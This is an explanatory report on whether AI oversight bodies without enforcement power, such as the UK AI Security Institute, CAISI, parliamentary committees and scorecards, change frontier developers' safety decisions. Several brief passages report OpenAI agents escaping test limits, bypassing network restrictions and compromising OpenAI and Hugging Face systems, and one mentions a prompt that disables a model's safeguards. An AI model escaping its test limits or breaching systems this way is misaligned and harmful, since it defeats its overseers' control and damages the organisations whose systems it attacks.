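# Can oversight bodies without enforcement power change AI developers' safety decisions?

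## What are non-binding oversight powers, and who holds them over AI developers?

A non-binding oversight power allows a body to warn, question, investigate, test or recommend, but leaves the final decision with the company. Most bodies that oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have few other powers over them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for instance, can examine a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic before its public release and tell the company about a dangerous weakness. If the company releases the model unchanged, AISI cannot issue an order or impose a fine.

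Enforcement power is the legal power to order, forbid, fine or suspend. The US Food and Drug Administration has this power over medical devices, including those that use machine learning. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, lists recalls, compulsory labelling changes and the withdrawal of marketing authorization among the agency's options. No British body has comparable power over the release of a frontier model. In November 2026, a House of Commons committee asked for a new regulator that would have it. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator would be able to make companies submit their safety claims to outside checks, halt high-risk training runs or tests, hold back or ban a release, and take a service offline if its risks prove uncontrollable.

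*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "control" for people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt it while that still alters the outcome. Warning, auditing, publishing and recommending don't qualify. That seems right as a definition, but it leaves open how often companies change course after a mere warning. The paper partly concedes that a challenge alone can work, because its proposed measure of control counts how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop them.

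### Committees that can compel evidence

Legislative committees fall between binding and non-binding power because some can force people to testify. Rost borrows a three-part test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: the overseer can see what the company does, can make the company justify it, and can impose consequences if the justification is poor. A committee with subpoena power can legally enforce the first two parts but not the third. It can require a chief executive to say whether the company tested a model for a particular danger and to hand over the results, but it cannot require the company to run the test.

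The power to compel evidence lets an oversight body demand attendance, testimony or documents, but gives it no power over the company's safety decisions. In the United States, a witness who defies a congressional subpoena risks prosecution for contempt of Congress. British committees have a weaker version. House of Commons Standing Order No. 152 lets departmental select committees send for people, papers and records, and the House can find a person who refuses in contempt, but it has not fined anyone for contempt since 1666. The power is weaker still over companies abroad, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) acknowledges that firms based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

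In practice, committees usually ask first, and this can be slow even when the other party is part of the government. On September 7, 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that a meeting requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months.

### The tools

| Tool | What the body does | What the company must do in return |
|---|---|---|
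| Public warning | Publishes its view that a model, a practice or the whole field is dangerous | Nothing |
| Hearing | Questions executives or staff, usually in public and sometimes under oath | Nothing if the body only invites; attend and answer truthfully if it can compel evidence and does so |
| Inquiry with recommendations | Gathers evidence, publishes findings and lists what companies or governments should do | Supply evidence where the body can compel it; no duty to adopt a recommendation |
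| Pre-release testing with advice | Examines a model before the public can use it, reports weaknesses to the developer and suggests fixes | Keep to the terms of any access agreement; no duty to take the advice |

The right-hand column contains few duties, and those concern evidence or access. None requires a company to change a model. In Britain, the government by convention replies to a select committee's report within two months, but a company criticised in the same report does not have to reply.

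The tools also overlap. A testing body can publish general advice that isn't tied to an inquiry or a particular model, as NIST, the US standards agency, did with its key practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation.

### Who holds them at the end of 2026

**AISI** is a UK government body, founded in 2023, that tests models by agreement with their developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to compel companies to share models and that only legislation could give it one. The minister Narayan (2026), in a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, described its task as assessing safeguards and suggesting mitigations. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access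 before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. A company can refuse, as Anthropic did in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

**CAISI**, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department, and also works by voluntary agreement. In late September 2026, a presidential order directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*, and CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The renaming gave it no power to block a model. Its duties include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks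 or biological weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed such agreements, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how CAISI uses even these modest powers. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, carried by La Nación, reported that the center had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials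 told the AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. The halt in publication probably matters most for CAISI's influence on companies, because a body that cannot give orders can embarrass a developer with a bad result only if it publishes that result.

**Parliamentary and congressional committees** draw their powers from the rules of their own chambers. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has the most developed position on frontier AI, and its report of November 18, 2026 names ten gaps in British safeguards. Much committee work reaches companies only indirectly, through questions to ministers. In one letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons committee asked the AI minister about OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits. (An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step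 tasks.) In the United States, the majority party chairs the committees that issue subpoenas, and the majority is about to change. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats after the November elections.

**City councils** can investigate as far as their charters and state law allow. New York City's charter lets council committees require sworn testimony and documents, which they could use in a hearing on AI risk. The council has no authority over how a company trains a model.

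The UN General Assembly created the **Independent International Scientific Panel on AI**, which can assess and warn but cannot summon anyone. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the panel's first thematic brief, dated September 21, 2026. It dealt with agents that had bypassed network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems, but OpenAI had no legal duty to respond.

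**Independent evaluators** are private organisations, such as the nonprofit METR, that examine models and company practices with the companies' permission. They rely on contracts and the companies' published promises. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that these promises expanded in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. An evaluator with such access could learn far more than a committee is likely to learn from a hearing, but would still depend on the company's invitation. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

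Auditors are slowly gaining a more established role. The White House's nonbinding accord with the leading developers now includes an end-of-December deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes California legislation that goes further, providing for a framework of independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. Compulsory independent testing in California is still a proposal.

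### The binding law beside them

Some AI developers do face binding rules. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines and, as a last resort, restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets comparable duties, and Illinois has also passed legislation on frontier developers. General law applies too. CalMatters reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. That same month, Governor Gavin Newsom's expert panel recommended a power to order the emergency shutdown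 of a dangerous model, but this is not yet law in California. Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and the US federal government has no equivalent of the EU Act. Britain and the US federal government therefore have only non-binding powers over whether a developer releases a risky model, and California has mostly non-binding ones.

### Safety decisions, from cheap to expensive

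A safety decision is a company's choice to test, fix, restrict, delay, pause or cancel a model or its training. The release date gets the most attention, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions. The earlier ones, which outsiders rarely see, include which evaluations to run, which training environments to filter and which incidents to classify as minor.

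What an oversight body asks for varies enormously in price. In rough order of cost to the company:

1. **Answering questions.** This takes staff time and perhaps an uncomfortable afternoon for an executive.
2. **Publishing a document**, such as a safety policy or a set of test results. Critics, and sometimes courts, can later hold the company to the text.
3. **Fixing a flaw.** Engineers lose days or weeks, but the company keeps its product and may end up with a better one.
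4. **Restricting a feature.** Customers lose something they wanted, and some may go to a competitor that still offers it.
5. **Delaying a release.** Revenue arrives late while rivals keep moving.
6. **Pausing training.** Expensive computers stand idle or turn to less valuable work, and later models may slip as well.
7. **Cancelling a model.** The company writes off much of what it spent and has nothing to sell in return.

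The first two steps leave the model unchanged, so they are responses to oversight more than safety decisions. They belong on the scale because oversight bodies get them most easily and because people often mistake them for the other steps. Step 3 is a repair. From step 4 upward, the company gives up or postpones something valuable, and the sums can be very large. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large has strong reasons to keep training and selling models.

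The order is approximate. A week's delay to a minor model costs less than shutting off a feature that brings in a large share of revenue, and a company might be glad to cancel a weak model. Decisions also don't always fit one step. On November 30, 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. That could be step 5 or step 6, depending on what the next stage was.

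What a safety measure costs the company also doesn't show how much it benefits the public, since a cheap repair can remove a serious danger and an expensive delay can achieve nothing if the company spends the time on marketing. Timing matters too, especially for open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters for anyone to download. Once copies have spread, the developer can no longer recall the model, so a warning that arrives the day after release is too late to change the decision to release it.

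## Why would an executive heed a body that cannot punish?

An oversight body without enforcement power can influence an executive's decision in three ways. It may warn the company of a problem that the company did not know about and would want to fix. It may expose the company's conduct to customers, staff, investors and courts. Or it may raise the chance of binding law, so that the company acts now to avoid a more burdensome obligation later. A single report can do all three, which makes it hard to tell afterwards why the company acted.

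### Information

Suppose an outside tester finds a prompt that disables a new model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Nobody needs to threaten the company into fixing this, because it didn't know about the problem, its engineers can block the prompt within a week, and its executives would rather hear about it from the tester now than from a newspaper after release.

A warning can change an executive's decision only if the tester has found something new, the finding reaches someone who can still change the release, and the company has its own reasons to want the flaw fixed. The last condition is hard to meet, because an executive can believe the warning and still release the model when the harm would fall on strangers and a delay would hurt the company. Information alone should therefore lead companies to fix flaws fairly often, but rarely to delay a release for long.

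A warning adds little when the developer already knows about the problem. A company that has trained a model and tested it for months usually knows more about it than an outside reviewer does. In that case, the executive learns only that an outsider knows too, and any effect the warning has comes from the risk of exposure.

Food producers face a similar problem. According to *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Food Safety Approaches* (2020), customer demand may lead producers to adopt safety measures voluntarily for some goods but not others, depending on how accurately consumers and producers perceive the risk of contamination. An inspector can correct a producer's mistake about the risk in private, but has to inform the public to correct consumers' mistakes.

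### When executives believe a warning

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send, bind nobody and can't be checked. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) surveys the theory. A public warning issued without evidence is close to a pure example. An executive who hears one has to ask whether the oversight body would have said the same thing if the facts had been different.

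A body that cannot punish can sometimes change an executive's decision. However, *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, explains that a speaker's messages convey nothing if the speaker wants the same response whatever the facts are. For example, a campaign group that wants companies to withhold every new model will call for them to withhold any particular one. The group may be right about that model, but an executive can't learn this from the call.

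An executive learns more from a warning when the body issues warnings selectively. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models have a serious flaw. If a body warns about all 100, each executive still knows only that her model has a 10% chance of being flawed. Suppose a more selective body warns about 9 of the 10 flawed models and, by mistake, 9 of the 90 sound ones. Half of the 18 models it warns about are flawed, so a warning raises the chance from 10% to 50%. The absence of a warning is also informative, because only 1 of the other 82 models is flawed.

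An executive can most obviously learn those rates from the body's past warnings. If most of them proved right, the next one carries more weight. But a record is much easier to build for some dangers than for others. A tester who reports a software weakness can be proved right or wrong within days, whereas a panel that warns about people losing control of future AI systems may wait years, and confirmation might come only from the disaster itself. Warnings that companies heed are also hard to confirm, because nobody sees the harm that the repair prevented.

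Most oversight bodies and companies want to avoid a disaster, but the body would usually accept more delay to do so. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much a better-informed speaker can convey to a listener whose interests only partly match the speaker's. In its model, the speaker can credibly report only a range that contains the truth, and the ranges become wider as the two sides' interests diverge.

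The standard version of their model shows why. In this invented example, an AI model's risk score is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The company wants one extra day of safety work per point, and the tester wants that total plus ten days. If the company took scores at face value, a tester who measured 30 would report 40 to get the extra days. The company would soon learn to mark the scores down, and the tester would inflate them further.

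The tester can credibly send only two messages, "below 30" and "above 30". The company responds to the first with 15 days of work and to the second with 65, the average for each range. A tester who measured exactly 30 wants 40 days, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so they gain nothing by misreporting. Testers with lower scores prefer to send the low message, and testers with higher scores prefer the high one. If the tester wanted 25 or more days beyond what the company would choose, the company would ignore every report. A body that company staff regard as sharing most of their aims can therefore tell them more than a hostile one can, even if both have measured the same thing.

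Executives have more reason to heed evidence that the company can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range. At the other end, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, and in between they can lie at a cost. A tester who hands over the exact prompts that broke a safeguard has little room to lie, because the company's engineers can repeat the attack in an afternoon without trusting the tester. The company can't check a forecast about future systems this way, so the forecast's weight depends on the forecaster's reputation and on how much a false alarm would damage that reputation.

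### Exposure

Exposure influences a company by changing how other people treat it. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) describes research in which companies do more than the law requires to please consumers who will pay for better conduct, to motivate workers and managers, and to attract investors. A critical report can turn these same people against a company. A written warning also matters in court, because the company will find it harder to argue later that it could not have foreseen the harm.

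Customers, staff, investors and courts must notice the oversight body's report, understand it, care about it and be able to act on it. Customers need another supplier, and staff need another employer. Investors need to see how the finding could affect future profits, and a court needs a legal duty that the company may have breached. If any of this is missing, the company can wait for the bad coverage to pass.

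Pressure from customers is probably a less dependable reason to heed such a body than people assume. In the model in *Self-Regulation of Pollution*, a firm cleans up voluntarily because customers will then pay a higher price, so the incentive grows with the firm's market power. A firm that must sell at the going price gains nothing by cleaning up. Yet market power also protects a company when its failings are exposed, because locked-in customers cannot easily leave. Customers also often aren't the people at risk. A business that buys an AI coding tool has little stake in whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. Some buyers may even treat a warning about dangerous capabilities as a reason to buy the model.

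But exposure can hurt a company without reducing its sales. In *The Use of Publicity as a Criminal Sanction Against Business Corporations*, Fisse argued that when courts and agencies publicise a company's offence, their main aims should be to lower the company's prestige and bring about government intervention. He did not think they should use publicity to inflict a financial loss.

He later tested the idea on real companies. In *Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders*, Fisse and Braithwaite (1983) relied mainly on interviews to study 17 transnational corporations that had been through a publicity crisis after allegations of harmful business conduct. They also drew on former employees, union officials, regulators, competitors, independent accountants and prosecutors, which helps because executives might flatter themselves.

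Only a few of the crises had financial effects, but executives described the experience as harmful and said it spurred reform. They spoke of lost prestige, both the company's and their own, falling morale, distraction from their work and humiliation in the witness box. The company pays a fine, but much of this harm falls on executives personally, as when a chief executive has to sit through questioning.

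All 17 cases led to some worthwhile reform, though many companies made only piecemeal changes. Courts convicted in only five cases, so criminal punishment cannot explain all the reforms.

Fisse and Braithwaite studied 17 companies that had all already had a publicity crisis. Their study can therefore show what a crisis does to executives, but not how often a critical report turns into a crisis, and most presumably don't. It also has no comparison group of similar companies that avoided such publicity, so some of the reforms might have happened anyway. Publicity was not always the only pressure, either. The witness box implies a court or an official inquiry, and the book's appendices reprint parts of two consent agreements, which suggests that some companies were also dealing with law enforcers, even where nobody was convicted.

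The study is good evidence of what bothers executives, but weak evidence of how reliably exposure changes conduct. It is even weaker evidence about expensive decisions, because a company can make a worthwhile reform to its procedures and still sell the same product. Fisse and Braithwaite wanted more legal force behind publicity. They recommended that courts be able to order publication of the details of an offence and make offenders disclose what they had reformed and whom they had disciplined.

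### The threat of binding law

A warning may also move a company because of what legislators might do next. The usual formal treatment comes from environmental economics, where Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a polluter who can either clean up by agreement or take its chances with the legislature. In its simplest form, the firm accepts a voluntary measure if

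cost of the measure ≤ *p* × *C*

where *p* is the probability of legislation if the firm refuses and *C* is what complying with that legislation would cost it. With a 25% chance of a law that would cost $400 million, the firm should accept any measure that costs up to $100 million.

*Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture slides from SRCC, draws the game behind the formula as a tree with three steps. The regulator first decides whether to offer the firm an agreement. If it does, the firm accepts or refuses. If there is no agreement, the legislature passes a law with probability *p*, and otherwise the firm does nothing and pays nothing. The regulator also has a limit, since it won't accept an agreement that does less good than leaving the matter to the legislature would do on average.

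There is usually room between the two limits. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), an earlier version of the work, showed that with a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, partly because the firm can choose its own methods and so clean up more cheaply. If voluntary clean-up costs half as much per unit, a 50% chance of legislation is enough to make the firm accept as much clean-up as the law would have required. A higher chance of legislation (*p*) generally leads to more clean-up. If *p* is high enough, the agreement may, but need not, reach the best level for society.

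So the threat must be believable, and the law must cost the company enough to matter. An executive who thinks the chance of legislation is 2% will pay up to $8 million to avoid the same $400 million law, which might cover a repair but not a long delay. Nobody can observe *p* directly, and executives and legislators may estimate it very differently. A recommendation such as the Californian panel's call for an emergency shutdown power presumably raises *p* somewhat. Millock and Salanié (2000), in *Collective Environmental Agreements*, found that agreements become less effective when firms are unsure how strict the government will be later, because a new administration may be more lenient or abandon its predecessor's threats.

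The formula also assumes that a firm that signs the agreement faces no legislation at all. Without that assumption, the firm should compare the cost of the measure with the *reduction* in *p*, multiplied by *C*. If signing only lowers the chance of a law from 25% to 15%, the most the firm should pay falls from $100 million to $40 million. It might pay more if the voluntary work would count towards compliance with a later law, and less if it feared that a concession would encourage legislators to ask for more.

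Non-binding oversight bodies have a serious weakness, which is that they cannot promise a company that no further rules will follow. A select committee cannot bind Parliament, and a testing institute has even less to offer. Fleckinger and Glachant treat this promise as the main difference between a true voluntary agreement, in which the regulator agrees not to seek further rules, and self-regulation, in which a company acts alone. Most of what AI developers have published about safety is closer to self-regulation.

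A company may still gain by acting alone, because doing so can reduce the threat of legislation. Segerson and Miceli treat *p*, the probability of legislation, as given. Fleckinger and Glachant let the regulator choose how hard to push for a bill, and it stops when more effort isn't worthwhile. A firm that fixes part of the problem early makes the bill less valuable, so the regulator pushes less hard, *p* falls, and the firm can bargain for a weaker agreement. In their model, this early self-regulation leaves society worse off if the regulator then negotiates an agreement, but better off if legislation is the regulator's only tool. A developer that publishes a modest safety policy just before a hearing could be doing the same thing, or it could simply believe in the policy.

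Companies can weaken the threat in other ways. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, starts from the fact that almost no voluntary agreement is legally binding. If the firm breaks its promise, the regulator can only go back to the legislature, which takes time. A firm that gives little weight to costs several years away may therefore sign just to postpone the law, with no intention of complying. Lobbying makes this worse, because a legislature that yields easily to lobbyists will pass a weak law, which leaves the firm with less to lose by breaking its promise.

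### Several companies under one threat

A general law would bind every developer, so each benefits if the others behave well enough to prevent it. In an invented example, five identical firms face a 25% chance of a law that would cost each of them $400 million, so the expected cost is $100 million per firm. A voluntary measure costs each firm $30 million. If all five adopt it, the legislature drops the bill. If fewer do, each adopter lowers the chance of the law by 3 percentage points.

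| How many firms adopt | Chance of the law | Expected cost to a firm that adopts | Expected cost to a firm that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | – | $100m |
| One | 22% | $118m | $88m |
| Four | 13% | $82m | $52m |
| All five | 0% | $30m | – |

If all five adopt the measure, each is $70 million better off than if none does. But a firm that acts alone spends $30 million to save $12 million (3% of $400 million), so it refuses. All five firms can reason this way and be left with a threat that each would have paid to remove.

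Once four firms have adopted the measure, however, the fifth can cut the chance of the law from 13% to zero by adopting it too. That is worth $52 million to the fifth firm, more than the $30 million the measure costs. Adoption by all five is therefore stable, because each firm knows that dropping the measure would bring back the threat of the law. But to reach that point, every firm has to trust the other four to adopt it.

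If the legislature would drop the bill once four firms had adopted the measure, each firm would want to be the fifth, which pays nothing and enjoys the same relief. Dawson and Segerson (2003) built the model in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* around this free riding. The paper's opening example has two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The government wants total emissions of 16 units and will impose a tax of $4 per unit if the firms don't reach that level voluntarily. Under the tax, each firm would cut its emissions to 8 units and keep $64.

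If both firms cut voluntarily to 8 units, each keeps $96. This outcome is fair but doesn't last, because either firm can go back to 10 units, keep $100 and leave the other to make up the difference. The other firm will then cut to 6 units, because the $84 it keeps is still more than the $64 it would keep under the tax. The firms meet the target, but one of them makes all the cuts, and the clean-up costs more in total than if they had shared it.

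Dawson and Segerson conclude from the general version that free riding does not prevent voluntary agreements from reaching their targets. This conclusion depends on the government having announced an exact target and on firms knowing that the tax will follow if they miss it. AI oversight mostly lacks both features. Millock and Salanié also object that a firm may not discover in time that another has defected. In their own model, firms cannot make up for a defector, and it is always possible that every firm defects.

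Real legislatures rarely say how much voluntary restraint would satisfy them, so no firm can count on its own restraint being what averts a law. The $12 million calculation is therefore probably closer to what an executive faces. Under the threat of a general law, each company then has a reason to wait for the others to act.

Economists have suggested some ways around this. Millock and Salanié would impose the ordinary regulation only on firms that stay out of the agreement, which requires a body with the power to regulate. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, point out that firms that join have a reason to cheat afterwards, and they model an agreement whose members pay an independent enforcer to monitor and penalise them. The extra cost means that fewer agreements can form, but those that do attract more members. Negotiating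 with a whole industry raises another problem, because in Manzini's *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000), the firm with the most aggressive attitude essentially determines the outcome for everyone.

Exposure avoids much of the free-riding problem because the harm falls on the company that the report names. If a published test result would cost one of the five invented firms $50 million in lost contracts and departing staff unless it adopted the $30 million measure, it should adopt the measure whatever the other four do. Their good behaviour doesn't protect it, and may make things worse by giving its customers a better alternative. However, the other four may have the same flaw, and if nobody has tested them, they feel no pressure to fix it.

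A body that wants to pressure companies through public exposure needs evidence about particular companies, which it often gets only with their consent. An executive who expects an embarrassing report has a good reason to refuse the next test. Testers can make refusal less likely by promising confidentiality, but then they can influence the company only through the information they give it.

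## Do public warnings and scorecards change what companies do?

For a public warning to affect a company's decision, the body issuing it must first know something worth publishing. Outsiders who have not tested a model can usually see only what its developer has published about it, so many warnings to AI companies are about documents that were late or lacked detail, and reveal little about how dangerous the model is.

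The oversight body also has to decide whom to name. If it warns "the AI industry", no particular executive has to respond, but if it names one company, that company can reply that its rivals do worse. Few customers, recruits or legislators read a watchdog's website, so the warning has to reach them through other people, mostly journalists, who find a ranking or a broken promise easier to write about than a finding about test methods.

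After a public warning or a bad score, a company can fix the problem, deny it, reword the promise it broke, or wait. Denial is easy if outsiders can't check the facts. Rewording is possible only when the company wrote the standard itself, as AI developers mostly have. Waiting works best when the oversight body has nothing further to publish. A scorecard that comes out twice a year makes waiting less appealing, because the same bad mark can reappear six months later.

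### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best measurement of publicity's effect comes from US workplace safety. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces and fines employers who break safety rules. In one example from the paper's 2017 draft, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 in April 2009 and immediately issued a press release that listed the hazards, such as missing guardrails. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

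A month later, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. Only about 1% of inspections led to penalties that large. Johnson could use the cutoff as something close to an experiment, because a workplace fined $41,000 is probably not much more dangerous than one fined $39,000, but OSHA was much more likely to publicise the larger fine. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at *other* workplaces near employers fined just above and just below the cutoff.

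OSHA had told only its own staff about the cutoff for press releases, so employers had no reason to bargain a fine down to just below it, and fines did not appear to bunch there. Publicity might change how often complaints and accidents bring inspectors to a workplace, so Johnson could measure compliance using inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points, and the analysis allows for this.

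One press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. The effect weakened with distance but persisted up to 50 kilometres away, and fewer workers suffered injuries, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. An inspection typically has a smaller effect, cutting later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020).

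Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of a single press release. The estimate in the 2017 draft of his paper was 40 or more, so the figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. Both estimates are large because many employers can read one press release, while an inspection mainly affects the workplace inspected.

However, OSHA could also fine these employers. Every press release described an inspection that had ended in a penalty, so a manager who read one learned that inspectors were active nearby, what they were looking for and how large the fines were. Johnson lists this as one possible reason for the improvement. The study isolates the effect of *announcing* a fine, because employers on both sides of the cutoff had paid fines. But it can't separate fear of embarrassment from fear of inspection, so it doesn't show what publicity achieves alone.

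Some evidence suggests that embarrassment mattered. Workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions, which suggests that managers feared what their workers would do with the news. This result isn't conclusive, because workers can trigger an OSHA inspection by complaining and strong unions probably help them do it, so managers may have feared inspections instead. Johnson's 2022 slides on *Regulation by Shaming* add that the effect was larger where local newspapers were strong. OSHA's former director said company lawyers had told him that their clients worried more about a press release than about a fine. One flavourings manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

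The neighbouring employers improved because they could be named next, so a report can also put pressure on companies it doesn't name. But OSHA can inspect a flavouring factory even if the owner objects, whereas an AI developer can often decline a test that would produce embarrassing results. Employees at AI companies may have as much bargaining power as a strong union because their skills are scarce, but nobody has measured whether they use it to press for safety improvements.

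### Grading companies on their own promises

OSHA could tell the readers of a Gainesville newspaper that a poultry plant lacked legally required guardrails. Most bodies that watch AI developers have no comparable rule to cite, so they hold companies to their voluntary commitments. Two sets of commitments matter most. In 2023, the White House obtained eight commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and 16 companies eventually signed them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out what capabilities would make a model too dangerous and what the company would do if a model had them.

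When a company is judged against its own commitments, it can't easily dismiss the standard as unworkable, as it could with an outsider's. A legislator who knows nothing about AI can also understand that a company promised a report and did not publish one. The disadvantage is that the company chooses how to word its commitments, so it can make them vague or easy to meet.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside testers and whether it reports its models' limitations. They then scored each of the 16 companies using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' learned parameters from theft,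 where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A company could score zero even if it had acted, because the scores count only adequate published evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. The scores also don't measure what companies would have done anyway. OpenAI might have done most of what earned its 83% even without its promises to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, which would help with this problem.

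Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the promises themselves in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These are harsh standards for a young industry, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

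The low scores matter to anyone who wants to issue a warning, because a critic can't catch a company breaking a vague or optional commitment. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like a pause in development, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, found that OpenAI's April 2025 framework requests some safety measures but requires none, and lets the chief executive reject the recommendations of the company's safety advisers.

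### Has grading improved the grades?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. The index covers conduct as well as documents. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, under 37 indicators in six areas, from public sources and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A (4.0) to F (0), and the institute averaged their grades. The previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December 2025.

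| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 (F) |

Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower in the July edition, and the average for all eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Some of these changes mean very little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, which could happen if one expert graded slightly more harshly. The July edition also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, which may have made it harder to score well. Still, the grades give no sign that being graded makes companies safer, though they don't rule it out, because nobody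 knows how the same companies would have behaved without an index.

Meta is the exception, but it is hard to tell whether the index caused its improvements. One improvement the index lists is a safety framework with more detail about how Meta identifies risks. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Those deadlines seem a more likely reason for the added detail than a desire for a better grade, though both could have contributed.

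Scorecards do seem able to get answers from companies. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part in the institute's survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition. Five submitted answers for the July edition too, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The answers covered topics that companies often keep private, such as whistleblowing policies. Answering required little of the companies, but it gives later critics more information to use.

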